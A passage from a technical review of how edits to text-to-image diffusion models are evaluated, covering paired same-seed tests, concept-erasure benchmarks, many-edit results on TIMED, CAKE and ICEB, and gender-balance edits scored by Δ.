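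*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds a second version of FID, called FID-SD, which compares the edited model's pictures with the unedited model's, so moving closer to real photographs no longer cancels out a change. But FID-SD still compares only groups of pictures. If an edit made the model draw cats for "a dog" and dogs for "a cat", and the test used both prompts equally often, the two groups could be almost identical and FID-SD close to zero.

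The model-editing studies discussed here each ran their own version of the FID test. A shared evaluation program would at least make their scores comparable. *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides one for concept erasure, with nine standard metrics, a common base model and a public leaderboard that records every method's settings.

### Comparing pictures from the same seed

A more direct test compares each picture with its counterpart from before the edit. The evaluator gives both models the same prompt and starting noise and measures the distance between the two pictures. With *f* as the unedited model, *g* as the edited one and *d* as the distance, the average change for a prompt *p* over *n* seeds is

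change(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*(*g*(*xᵢ*, *p*), *f*(*xᵢ*, *p*))

Gu and colleagues wanted an edited model to produce the same picture as before the edit when given the same noise and an unrelated prompt, and this test measures that directly. It needs no list of possible changes, so one calculation can detect a missing ear, a different background or a new colour.

The result depends on the distance measure. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's responses at corresponding places in two pictures, so it is sensitive to position. Comparing the vectors CLIP's image encoder produces for each whole picture gives less weight to position and more to content, but may miss fine damage such as an extra toe.

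Studies of concept erasure often generate matching pictures without comparing them pair by pair. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) defines preservation as the difference between two models' images from the same input, but it scores each model's images with a concept detector and CLIP and compares the totals. The totals can stay the same even if every picture changes.

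#### Why harmless edits change pixels

A paired test cannot require identical pictures from every method. As He and colleagues point out, TIME and ReFACT change components that process every prompt, so they also change the calculations for unrelated words. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) notes that even small changes to a model's parameters can spread through the repeated denoising steps and alter unrelated concepts.

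With the edited matrices, the first step from noise produces a slightly different unfinished image, which is the input to the second step. Each of the remaining 49 steps adds another small difference. If each step also enlarged existing differences by 5%, a difference from the first step would be about 11 times as large at the end (1.05⁴⁹ ≈ 10.9). A small early difference could also determine whether a cat faces left or right, and both pictures would be equally good.

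EmbEdit can be used to check the test procedure. When a prompt doesn't contain an edited word, EmbEdit's paired distance should be exactly zero. Any other result suggests that the seed, a setting or another source of randomness differed between the paired runs.

#### Setting a tolerance

The ordinary variation between seeds gives a scale for these distances. For each prompt, the unedited model draws a set of pictures with different seeds, and the evaluator calculates the average distance between them. Dividing the average same-seed change by this figure gives a ratio:

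- Near 0, the edit has hardly changed the pictures.
- Near 1, each picture differs from its counterpart about as much as from any other picture for that prompt.
- Well above 1, the edit has moved the pictures outside the model's usual range.

A ratio near 1 is still ambiguous, because the edited model may have replaced one healthy cat with another. A threshold like the one Gu and colleagues use for CLIP scores, *μ* − 2*σ*, could help separate harmless replacements from damage. The evaluator can calculate each unedited picture's average distance from the other unedited pictures, then take the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of these averages. An edited picture is suspicious if its average distance from the unedited pictures is above *μ* + 2*σ*.

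Suppose *μ* is 0.60 and *σ* is 0.04 for "a cat", which gives a tolerance of 0.68. Two edited pictures each differ from their same-seed counterparts by 0.45. The first has an average distance of 0.61 from the unedited set and passes, so it is probably an ordinary cat in a new pose. The second has an average distance of 0.73, so a person or a judge should inspect it. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 2% of unedited pictures would exceed the tolerance, so the edit suggests damage only if a higher percentage of edited pictures exceed it.

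This test can miss a loss of variety. If the edited model produces nearly the same typical cat for every seed, each picture may still pass. The evaluator should therefore also check that the edited model's pictures differ from one another about as much as the original model's did.

For the edited subject, the reference set should come from the destination prompt. After an edit that adds glasses to a celebrity, the edited model's pictures should fall within the usual range of the unedited model's pictures of that celebrity wearing glasses. If *d* is a distance between faces, this test would reject the stranger's face from ReFACT. None of the published tests on TIMED or RoAD discussed here uses such a tolerance.

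### Wider searches in concept erasure

Research on concept erasure tests side effects more systematically than research on model editing does. EraseBench, the benchmark from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, groups more than 100 concepts by how they relate to the erased one. A concept may look similar to the erased one, share its artistic style, belong to the same category or form a familiar pair with it, such as the sun and the moon. Each concept has at least ten prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. The study tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion.

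Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built SEE from 79 everyday objects. They combined each object with a size, a colour and a material, any of which could be left out. Each attribute has three options, so there are 4³ = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They tested six methods, generating four images per prompt with the same seeds before and after erasure.

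The table shows results from CLIP's classifications. The last column gives the range across methods.

| Test | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| EraseBench: similar-looking objects drawn correctly | 85.0% | 64.3–82.7% |
| EraseBench: artists with similar styles drawn correctly | 69.0% | 22.8–61.0% |
| EraseBench: other half of a familiar pair drawn correctly | 88.5% | 57.5–86.1% |
| SEE: concepts to be kept drawn correctly | 92.2% | 53.3–66.9% |
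| SEE: attribute appears on the wrong object | 35.0% | 52.1–61.1% |

UCE lost only 2.3 points on similar-looking objects in EraseBench, but 25 points on the concepts to be kept in SEE. The larger loss is surprising because SEE's kept concepts include unrelated objects such as forks and handbags. SEE's longer prompts may be part of the reason. Saha and colleagues found the worst damage among concepts close to the target. Three vision-language models gave results within a few points of CLIP's.

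EraseBench also shows that a classifier can miss a loss of picture quality. After UCE erased "cat", a model trained on human feedback scored the pictures 72.4 for freedom from visible defects, down from 87.7. Yet in tests of ten different erasures, CLIP recognized similar-looking objects almost as often as before. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that UCE had not erased. They generally preferred the original model's pictures for quality and found them less distorted. The original model's advantage was smaller when they judged how well a picture matched its label.

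When *Erasing More Than Intended?* added similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve, the model drew them better but still with distortions.

#### Finding neighbours automatically

Most benchmarks test only for the damage their designers expect. According to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, earlier studies typically tested whether a model could still draw random objects unrelated to the target. *EMMA* adds objects that look similar to the target.

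Moon and colleagues automate the choice of neighbours. For each erased concept, they take the 100 words in the dictionary database WordNet that are closest to it by CLIP similarity, and generate ten pictures of each. They also check whether pictures include the other physical things mentioned in the prompt, using a language model to list those things and a vision-language model to look for them. The benchmark has 33 target concepts, with about 16,000 prompts for each across all its tests. None of the seven erasure methods tested was best in every respect.

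Similarity between words may still be a poor guide to where damage occurs. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) links the severity of damage to how strong the erasure is and how entangled the concepts are in the model. It argues that entanglement can arise in the image-generating part of the model as well as in the text encoder. A list of similar words would miss some of the entangled concepts.

*I-CARE* avoids guessing by testing every edited model on every concept in a set. In one example from Benitez Pereira and colleagues, a method called SPARE replaced George W. Bush with a child, which also damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger. In another, replacing one type of waterfall with the moon damaged pictures of another type. Because these erasures specify a replacement, they closely resemble edits with a source and a destination.

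UnlearnCanvas, another erasure benchmark, measures damage within a category separately from damage across categories. After an artistic style is erased, for example, it tests both other styles and ordinary objects. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that the method ESD preserved other concepts well when the target was a style, but much less well when it was an object. UCE also reduced the quality of concepts it was supposed to keep.

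### Adapting the tests to model editing

Tests of whether an erased concept has disappeared don't help much with an edit that makes dogs green, because the dogs should remain. Tests of whether everything else is preserved need only small changes. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds another such test, which scores how well a model retains harmless concepts that usually appear alongside the target.

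| Borrowed from | Test after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog" |
|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Whether "a dog and a chair" gives a green chair |
| Moon and colleagues | Whether "a dog with a ball on a beach" still includes the ball and the beach |
| Moon and colleagues | Whether the 100 words closest to "dog", apart from kinds of dog, still give ordinary pictures |
| *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* | Whether "a leash" and "a kennel" stay the same |
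| *Erasing More Than Intended?* | Whether pictures of cats and wolves have more visible defects |
| Benitez Pereira and colleagues | Whether the subjects of all the other edits stay the same |

The chair test would fill the clearest gap, since none of the eleven prompts in TIMED's green-dog entry names a second object. Arad and colleagues show one successful case, in which a ReFACT edit made apples look like avocados but the prompt "an apple and a lemon" still produced a lemon. This is a selected example, so we can't infer from it how often such prompts succeed.

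This test needs an oracle as well as a baseline, because in SEE even the unedited model put the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of pictures. For the green-dog edit, the evaluator should count green chairs in the unedited model's pictures for both "a dog and a chair" (the baseline) and "a green dog and a chair" (the oracle). If the edited model draws more green chairs than the oracle, the edit miscolours the chair more often than stating the colour in the prompt would.

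Word order could matter too. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the encoding of "chair" can depend on an earlier "dog" but not on a later one. ReFACT changes the vector for "dog" inside that encoder, so it might alter the chair more often in "a dog and a chair" than in "a chair and a dog". Testing both orders would show whether this happens.

The search for close words needs a filter, because many of the words closest to "dog" will be breeds that the edit should affect. WordNet records which words name kinds of other things, so a program could use it to move the breeds to the positive prompts. Testing 100 words for each of TIMED's 104 edits, with ten pictures per word, would require 104,000 pictures. At the 7.32 seconds per picture that Gu and colleagues measured, this would take about 211 hours on one graphics card.

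Testing every edit on the other subjects takes less work and needs no new prompts. Each of the 104 edited models would generate pictures from the source prompts of the other 103 entries, which makes 10,712 combinations of model and prompt. Generating four pictures for each would take about 87 hours. An evaluator could compare them with the unedited model's pictures from the same seeds, then generate more for the combinations where the difference exceeds the tolerance. The evaluator would have to leave entries with the same source prompt, such as the two for "subway", out of each other's tests.

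## Testing many edits in one model

The standard tests on TIMED and RoAD load a fresh copy of the model for every edit. A provider who wants the model to depict blue roses, wooden plinths and a new prime minister needs all three edits in the same copy.

Scores from edits tested one at a time in fresh copies are a poor guide to how a model with many edits will perform, because edits can disturb each other. With 82 edits, there are 6,642 ordered pairs in which the first edit could disturb the second, and single-edit tests cover none of them. Fitting many edits at once is also harder for the editing method. One TIME edit sets new outputs for at most 308 vectors of 768 numbers each, so a matrix can usually meet all the targets. With 82 edits, there are up to 25,256 vectors, and the matrix can only approximate the targets.

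### All at once or one after another

Simultaneous editing computes a single change to the original weights to make all the edits. Sequential editing makes one edit at a time, each starting from the previously edited model. TIME, UCE and EMCID can edit simultaneously, while ReFACT edits sequentially.

The simplified case from the discussion of "dog" and "wolf" shows the difference. Each word is one vector of length 1, the two overlap by 0.8, and λ is 0.1. One edit should make dogs green and the other should make wolves purple. If the dog edit comes first, "dog" receives 91% of the green change and "wolf" receives 73% of it. The wolf edit then corrects "wolf", but 73% of this correction also reaches "dog". Solving for both edits together gives a very different result:

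| | Share of the green change | Share of the purple change |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog", both edits at once | 81% | 14% |
| "Wolf", both edits at once | 14% | 81% |
| "Dog", edited first | 38% | 73% |
| "Wolf", edited second | 7% | 91% |

In the sequential case, the dog edit would have passed a test run right after it, but the wolf edit then undid it. Sequential editing also lets the model drift from its original weights, because TIME's penalty measures only the distance from the latest ones.

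A provider whose corrections arrive over time can still edit simultaneously by keeping the original weights and reapplying all the corrections to them whenever the list changes. This suits EMCID because the provider could reuse earlier fits and repeat only the insertion. Xiong and colleagues report that fitting a concept takes up to 92 seconds, while inserting 300 fitted concepts together takes less than 10.

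Simultaneous editing cannot handle two edits with the same source prompt, such as TIMED's two for "subway". If they require the keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ for the same vector *c*, the matrix that minimizes

‖*W*′*c* − *k*₁‖² + ‖*W*′*c* − *k*₂‖²

gives *W*′*c* = (*k*₁ + *k*₂)/2, which is halfway between pizza and sushi. In a sequence, the later edit would mostly replace the earlier one. Neither result says anything useful about the method, so a test of many edits should include only one of the two.

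### Entries that contradict each other

Entries with different source prompts can also conflict. TIMED has an edit that makes cats green, but its green-dog entry lists "a cat" as a negative. After both edits, a green cat is correct for the cat entry and a failure for the dog entry. The Harry Potter characters have the same problem, since Hagrid counts as a neighbour of Harry Potter and TIMED also has an edit that makes Hagrid female.

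Orgad and colleagues mention removing only entries with the same source text, which left 82 entries, so their specificity score may count some correct pictures as errors.

Conflict was only one reason He and colleagues cut the 104 entries to 77. They also dropped edits that the model handled badly, such as blue bananas, which makes the remaining set easier. Their list of removed entries doesn't include plinth and pedestal, their own example of a conflict. Instead, the researchers seem to have counted a wooden pedestal as a success.

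A more consistent approach would be to check each negative prompt against every other edit in the model and exclude only those that conflict. The single-edit test could then use the same prompts, so any difference in scores would come from the number of edits.

The forced choice can also miss changes caused by other edits. For an entry about green dogs, it compares a picture of a fox with "a fox" and "a green fox", so a fox that a different edit has turned purple will probably pass. In a model with many edits, every negative needs a test for any change, such as a comparison with the unedited model's picture from the same seed.

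### Results on TIMED and RoAD

The published results come from different sets of entries and different settings:

| Edits in one model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 from TIMED, simultaneous, version 1.4 | TIME, λ = 1,000 | 89% | 75% | 47% |
| 77 from TIMED, sequential, version 1.4 | TIME | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| 77 from TIMED, sequential, version 1.4 | EmbEdit | 96.6% | 86.4% | 69.9% |
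| 77 from TIMED, sequential, XL | TIME | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| 77 from TIMED, sequential, XL | EmbEdit | 90.6% | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| RoAD, sequential, version 1.4 | ReFACT | 92.3% | 83.5% | 80.4% |
| RoAD, sequential, version 1.4 | EmbEdit | 91.2% | 82.4% | 88.2% |

With 82 simultaneous edits, TIME makes the requested changes about as often as it does with one. Generality is 6 points higher than in the single-edit test, but specificity is 21 points lower. One likely reason is that many TIMED edits add the same attributes, such as green, purple or female, and so can reinforce each other on both related prompts and neighbours. Contradictory entries could account for the whole drop in specificity only if about 87 of the 410 negatives had gone from always passing to always failing, so much of the damage is probably real.

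Sequential editing with TIME produced only noise. The FID was 243 on version 1.4 and 308 on XL, compared with about 40 and 38 before the edits. He and colleagues report no efficacy, generality or specificity for these models, which is sensible because a forced choice between two texts would assign even noise to one of them. They report CLIP scores, but the two for version 1.4 appear to be swapped, since TIME's noise scores higher (30.75) than EmbEdit's normal pictures (18.92).

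This collapse does not show that TIME always fails when edits are made in sequence. Orgad and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1,000 for their 82 edits, but He and colleagues do not state which value they used for the sequential test. Gu and colleagues also often got noise from TIME when they inserted many edits at once. The strength of the penalty may matter as much as whether the edits are made in sequence or all at once, and testing both modes over a range of λ would separate these effects.

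EmbEdit avoids most of these problems because each edit changes only the embeddings of its own words, so additional edits should have little effect on a prompt with one edited word. Its generality on XL still rose from 77.9% with single edits to 89.2% with 77 edits at once, probably because the set excluded the 27 dropped entries. Specificity fell by 7 points on version 1.4 and 11 on XL, even though the selection removed some conflicts. A negative prompt is more likely to contain an edited word when more words are edited.

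Arad and colleagues tested ReFACT by making 90 edits in sequence, alternating between TIMED and RoAD entries, and measuring the model after every ten. Across three different orders, they found only a slight drop in efficacy, generality and specificity. But averages can hide the loss of individual edits. Among the first ten, the edits to the British monarch and to daffodils survived, while the one that turned carnations into foxgloves weakened after 20 edits, when the model began to draw other flowers. Reporting each edit's score immediately after the edit and again at the end would show how many had faded.

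He and colleagues found more damage to neighbours. After sequential edits on RoAD, ReFACT's specificity was 17 points below the unedited model's, compared with a loss of 4 points for single edits in the tests by Arad and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. ReFACT also took about 90 seconds per edit, compared with 0.37 seconds for EmbEdit.

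### Batches on CAKE

Gu and colleagues inserted CAKE's edits in batches of 1, 10, 25, 50 and all 100. Their overall score is the geometric mean of the five test scores, including those for paraphrases and pairs of people:

| Edits in the model | TIME | ReFACT | EMCID | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 77.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 77.2 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 30.4 | 75.5 |
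| 50 | 0.1 | 21.6 | 29.3 | 75.9 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 74.8 |

After all the edits, ReFACT keeps 57% of its single-edit score, EMCID 62% and MPE 96%. About half of the loss for ReFACT and EMCID occurs within the first ten edits, so a test with ten edits would show much of it.

TIME clearly failed, since its pictures were often just noise. Another kind of average might still have given it results above zero, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of the five scores is zero.

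ReFACT and EMCID keep more of their scores on RoAD (64% and 78%) than on CAKE, while MPE keeps slightly less (94%). CAKE's edits probably interfere with each other more because its 100 roles come from ten categories, with ten roles in each. "The CEO of Tesla" and "the CEO of IBM" differ by one word but should produce images of different people. CAKE's score also includes the two harder tests of spread, which RoAD lacks.

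ReFACT does worse here than in the sequential tests with a forced choice, possibly because of the scoring rule. Gu and colleagues require a minimum CLIP score, which is more likely than a forced choice to reject edits that later edits have partly undone.

MPE leaves the image model unchanged, so its edits cannot damage each other, but it can still choose the wrong edit from a longer list. With 100 edits, its retrieval model found the right edits for every prompt that repeated the edited wording, for 96.3% of paraphrases and for 91.7% of prompts about two people. If success on the last two tests fell in proportion, the overall score would be multiplied by (0.963 × 0.917)^(1/5), or about 0.975, which would account for most of MPE's small loss.

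### ICEB: hundreds of edits to ImageNet classes

Xiong and colleagues built the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark (ICEB) in 2024 to test up to 300 edits in one model. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, mostly animals and objects. Each edit replaces one class with another, such as timber wolf with tiger.

They constructed it in four steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote prompts that describe a scene with a member of each class.
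2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated pictures from the prompts, and ViT-B, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, scored them. Xiong and colleagues kept a prompt only if the classifier's confidence in the right class was above 0.5, and dropped classes that lost most of their prompts. This left 3,300 prompts for 666 classes.
3. They drew 300 of these classes at random as sources.
4. For each source, they found the five closest of the other 366 classes by CLIP text distance and drew the destination from those five.

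Another 900 prompts use simple templates, such as "an image of" followed by the name. Comparing results on the two kinds of prompt shows whether an edit that works for plain phrases also works for full scenes.

#### The six metrics

The classifier gives each picture a confidence for every ImageNet class. Let *p*(*a* → *b*) be its average confidence in class *b* for the unedited model's pictures of *a*, and *p*′(*a* → *b*) the same for the edited model. For a source *s*, its destination *d*, another name *a* for the source, and an unedited class *h*, the metrics are the averages of these differences:

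| Metric | Prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source Forget, efficacy | Template | *p*(*s* → *s*) − *p*′(*s* → *s*) |
| Source Forget, generalization | ChatGPT | *p*(*s* → *s*) − *p*′(*s* → *s*) |
| Source2Dest, efficacy | Template | *p*′(*s* → *d*) − *p*(*s* → *d*) |
| Source2Dest, generalization | ChatGPT | *p*′(*s* → *d*) − *p*(*s* → *d*) |
| Alias2Dest | ChatGPT | *p*′(*a* → *d*) − *p*(*a* → *d*) |
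| Holdout Delta | ChatGPT | *p*′(*h* → *h*) − *p*(*h* → *h*) |

Suppose an edit from timber wolf to tiger lowers the average confidence in "timber wolf" from 0.80 to 0.10 and raises the confidence in "tiger" from 0 to 0.60. Source Forget is 0.70 and Source2Dest is 0.60. The gap comes from pictures that no longer look like a wolf but have not become a clear tiger. A forced choice between the two names would hide this. Holdout Delta is negative when the edits damage classes that should have stayed the same.

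Source2Dest averages the classifier's confidence rather than counting successes, so a score of 0.5 could mean that half the pictures are perfect or that every picture is doubtful. Its maximum is below 1, because the classifier is not fully confident even about ordinary pictures of the destination. Xiong and colleagues don't report an oracle for this maximum, although the unedited model's confidence *p*(*d* → *d*) would provide one.

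#### Results for 30 to 300 edits

EMCID kept a high Source2Dest score up to 300 edits with relatively little damage to other classes, while the other methods deteriorated quickly. After 30 edits, only EMCID, ReFACT and the erasure method ESD-x still drew the unedited classes well, but ReFACT and ESD-x no longer made their edits reliably.

At 100 edits, EMCID scored 0.53 on Source2Dest with the ChatGPT prompts. Its Holdout Delta was −0.14, meaning that the classifier's confidence in unedited classes fell by 14 percentage points on average. The other methods did much more damage, but a provider would still notice this drop.

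EMCID's success may owe something to the way it protects existing knowledge. Its simultaneous update to an MLP matrix *W* is

*W*′ = *W* + α(*V*\* − *WK*₁)*K*₁ᵀ[(1 − α)*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + α*K*₁*K*₁ᵀ]⁻¹

Here *K*₁ contains the keys of the edited concepts, *V*\* their new values, and *K*₀ keys from a large set of image captions. A larger α strengthens the edits and weakens the protection. TIME uses the identity matrix in place of EMCID's *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, so it protects every direction equally, while EMCID protects most the directions that ordinary captions use. ReFACT uses a similar matrix estimated from Wikipedia text, and its pictures also remained coherent after many edits. However, EMCID and ReFACT both edit the text encoder, so these tests cannot separate the effect of the protection from the effect of where the edits are made.

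#### Correcting 140 misunderstood names

ICEB's other task is closer to something a provider might need. It uses the 140 less common class names, such as "snowbird", that Stable Diffusion 1.4 misunderstands. An edit should make each name produce the same thing as the familiar name, and 700 prompts test the results after all 140 edits:

| | Unedited model | UCE | EMCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source2Dest, template prompts | | −0.03 | 0.57 |
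| Source2Dest, ChatGPT prompts | | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| Holdout Delta | | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| FID | 13.93 | 138.42 | 15.00 |

UCE ruined the model, although Xiong and colleagues gave it 200 ImageNet classes to preserve. Its Source2Dest score was negative, which means the classifier found the right class less often than before the edits. EMCID corrected many of the names, but its score was about 40% lower for full scenes than for template prompts.

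Xiong and colleagues attribute UCE's failure to its objective, which considers only the text and not the diffusion process, but their own results give this explanation little support. In the test with 100 class edits, a version of EMCID fitted only to the text encoder's output scored 0.51 on Source2Dest and −0.14 on Holdout Delta, almost the same as the full method's scores.

The number of edits a method can handle also depends on the kind of edit. In tests that erased artists' styles by replacing each name with "art", EMCID preserved other artists' styles only slightly better than UCE when there were fewer than 100 erasures. UCE broke down by 500, while EMCID caused little overall damage even at 1,000. Replacing many names with the same general word requires smaller changes to the model than turning each of 100 animals into a different one.

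#### What ImageNet gains and loses

ImageNet supplies enough classes for hundreds of edits, along with alternative names and a classifier that can assign a picture to something other than the source or destination. The writers don't need to invent comparison texts such as "a polar sloth". Choosing destinations from the nearest classes makes the test harder for the classifier, which has to distinguish similar things.

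ICEB can only test changes from one ImageNet class to another, so it can't test edits like making dogs green or updating who is president, which are the kinds in TIMED and CAKE. Few providers would want to turn timber wolves into tigers, so the main task measures a method's capacity better than its usefulness. The same classifier filters the prompts and scores the results, so its mistakes can affect both stages, as CLIP's can in TIMED. A class-level score would also miss deformities in a wolf that is still recognizable as a wolf.

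### Sequential edits in unified models

UniKE, the 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, has far more edits, covering 2,971 subjects, and applies them sequentially. Across its nine combinations of model and editing method, the text edits succeeded 58% to 78% of the time, so the language models still retained many of them. However, the test checks only the first token of the new answer, so fewer edits could pass a stricter test.

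Attributes were harder to edit than relations in every combination of editing method and model. With MEMIT on OmniGen2, for example, 34% of attribute edits and 70% of relation edits succeeded in text. Only 9% of that model's pictures were correct overall.

UniKE's main results don't include single-edit scores, so readers can't tell how many pictures failed because the edits interfered with each other and how many would have failed after a single edit. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, would give an estimate. Repeating the full sequence in several orders, as Arad and colleagues did with 90 edits, would also show whether the early edits fade.

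## Edits that aim at a mix of outcomes

After an edit that makes dogs green, every picture of a dog should show a green one, but an edit against gender stereotypes should produce a mix. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a man for nearly every "CEO", and a provider who wants to correct this needs pictures of both women and men. Success therefore has to be judged across the whole set of pictures. A model that switched from drawing only men to drawing only women would still get the top efficacy score.

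### The profession test

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 35 professions. Each source prompt names a profession, such as "A CEO", and the destination prompt adds the gender that the model rarely draws, as in "A female CEO" or "A male nurse". They took the professions and their stereotypes from a list compiled from US labour statistics, but reversed a stereotype where the model's pictures contradicted it. For example, the list labels tailors as stereotypically female, but the model drew mostly men.

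The edited matrices treat the word "CEO" the same way for every seed, so any mix must come from the starting noise. A partial edit moves "CEO" partway towards "female CEO", after which some seeds produce a woman and others still produce a man. The penalty λ controls how far the word moves. Orgad and colleagues searched for a separate λ for each profession, aiming for 45% to 55% women from prompts such as "A photo of a CEO". For CEOs they chose 60,000, compared with 0.1 for TIME's ordinary edits.

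They then tested the edited model on five other prompts: a painting of a CEO, a CEO working, a CEO laughing, a CEO in the workplace and "A CEO digital art". The model drew 24 images for each, and CLIP labelled every image as male or female. If *F* is the percentage of images showing women, the score is

Δ = |*F* − 50| / 50

Δ is 0 for a balanced set and 1 for a set with only one gender. For CEOs, *F* rose from 4.0% to 35.2%, so Δ fell from 0.92 (46/50) to about 0.30 (14.8/50).

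Averaged over the 35 professions, Δ fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The results for individual professions vary widely (Δ here is calculated from the percentages shown):

| Profession | Women before | Women after | Δ before | Δ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Tailor | 25.6% | 70.4% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
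| Nurse | 100.0% | 92.0% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Designer | 52.0% | 33.6% | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The edit overshot for teachers and tailors, leaving the model with the opposite stereotype for each. Both still count as improvements because Δ ignores direction. The results for nurses hardly changed. Bakers, clerks, cooks, counsellors, designers and supervisors ended further from balance than they started. All six had been fairly balanced before the edit, so a provider would have done better not to edit them.

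### Why a balanced model does not score zero

The oracle in this test is the unedited model with "male" or "female" inserted at random in each prompt. It should be almost perfectly balanced, yet its average Δ is 0.142. Most of this comes from small samples. Orgad and colleagues calculated Δ on 8 seeds at a time, which gives 40 images per profession, and averaged three such results. In 40 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 20 by about 2.5 on average, and 2.5/20 is 0.125. Δ treats a surplus and a shortage of women the same, so these differences don't cancel out in the average.

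For a balanced model and *n* independent images, the expected score is roughly

Δ ≈ √(2 / π*n*) ≈ 0.8 / √*n*

This gives 0.13 for 40 images, 0.07 for 120 and 0.04 for 500. A study with more images will therefore report a lower Δ for the same well-balanced model. The effect is small for a strongly skewed profession, where *F* varies by chance but stays on the same side of 50%. Recalculating TIME's average from all the images for each profession lowers it only from 0.28 to 0.26, so most of the remaining imbalance is real.

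A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which compares gender stereotypes across generations of image models, uses an interval of ±9.8 percentage points, the usual 95% interval for 100 images. Of its 80 combinations of occupation and open-source model, 16 fell within 9.8 points of 50%, and the study treats these as only indicative. By the same standard, TIME's results for housekeepers and farmers are both compatible with gender balance.

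### Other methods on the same task

Later papers used the same Δ, but with different professions, prompts and numbers of images:

| Reported in the paper on | Professions | Method | Δ before | Δ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2023 | 35 | TIME, a separate λ for each profession | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| TIME, 2023 | 35 | TIME, all professions in one model | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| UCE, 2023 | 35 | TIME | 0.67 | 0.44 |
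| UCE, 2023 | 35 | TIME with a list of concepts to preserve | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| UCE, 2023 | 35 | UCE | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| EmbEdit, 2024 | 6 | TIME | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| EmbEdit, 2024 | 6 | EmbEdit | 0.72 | 0.12 |

He and colleagues give a starting score of 0.598 for their six professions, but their own percentages yield 0.72, so EmbEdit's improvement is larger than they report. Its final score of 0.12 is close to the oracle's 0.10. They say EmbEdit beats TIME on every profession, but TIME came closer to balance for farmers (48.4% women, against 55.6% for EmbEdit).

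EmbEdit's lead over TIME is less certain than it appears in the table. In the original tests by Orgad and colleagues, TIME's average on the same six professions was about 0.17, compared with 0.31 in the later test. Most of the difference comes from housekeepers, who were 56% women in the original test and 87% in the later one. Both methods require someone to choose the strength of each edit, and how carefully they choose may matter as much as the method. When He and colleagues replaced their manual settings with an automatic rule, EmbEdit's Δ rose from 0.12 to 0.44. The rule took hairdressers from 77% women to 17% and left housekeepers at 92%.

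UCE automates the choice by measuring the model's pictures as it goes. For each profession, Gandikota and colleagues add adjustable amounts of "male" and "female" to the profession's vector *c*, so that its target value is

*v*\* = *W*(*c* + α₁*a*₁ + α₂*a*₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the vectors for the two attributes. After each round of edits, the model generates validation images, CLIP estimates the share of each gender, and the algorithm adjusts α₁ and α₂ in proportion to the remaining gap. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the algorithm adds it to the list of concepts to preserve. CLIP also labels the 250 images per profession used for the final scores, so any consistent error in its labels would make the edit miss its target without the scores revealing it.

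EMCID also adjusts its edits over several rounds. Xiong and colleagues found it about as good as UCE at correcting many professions at once and better at correcting a single profession.

UCE did much worse in a later retest. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 500 images for each of four occupations, with the prompt "face of a nurse" and its equivalents. They measured fairness discrepancy, which for two groups is Δ/√2. UCE lowered it from 0.564 to 0.412, equivalent to a fall in Δ from about 0.80 to 0.58. Their own method, CO-ALIGN, which adjusts both the text encoder and the diffusion model, lowered it to 0.032, or a Δ of about 0.05, which is close to what chance alone would produce in 500 images from an unbiased model. The new prompts may explain part of UCE's poor result, since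 its published settings came from prompts with different wording.

Mansi and colleagues also check whether the pictures still show the profession, which Δ does not measure. A vision-language model labels each picture as the profession, its male or female version, or "None", and the share of "None" answers is the incoherence rate. UCE and several other methods made the mix of genders more even but produced more pictures that no longer showed a nurse or a doctor. A gender classifier would still count the faces in such pictures. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) similarly reports a concept consistency score alongside its measures of gender and racial variety. Its tests on FLUX, with 100 images per profession, showed severe gender skews for carpenters and judges before any correction.

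### The mix changes with the wording

The share of women in the unedited model's images depends heavily on the words around the profession. Orgad and colleagues found 36% women for "A painting of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace". For designers, the share was 76% in paintings and 16% for "a designer laughing". The percentages fit 25 images per prompt rather than the stated 24, so the designer figures correspond to 19 and 4 women. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

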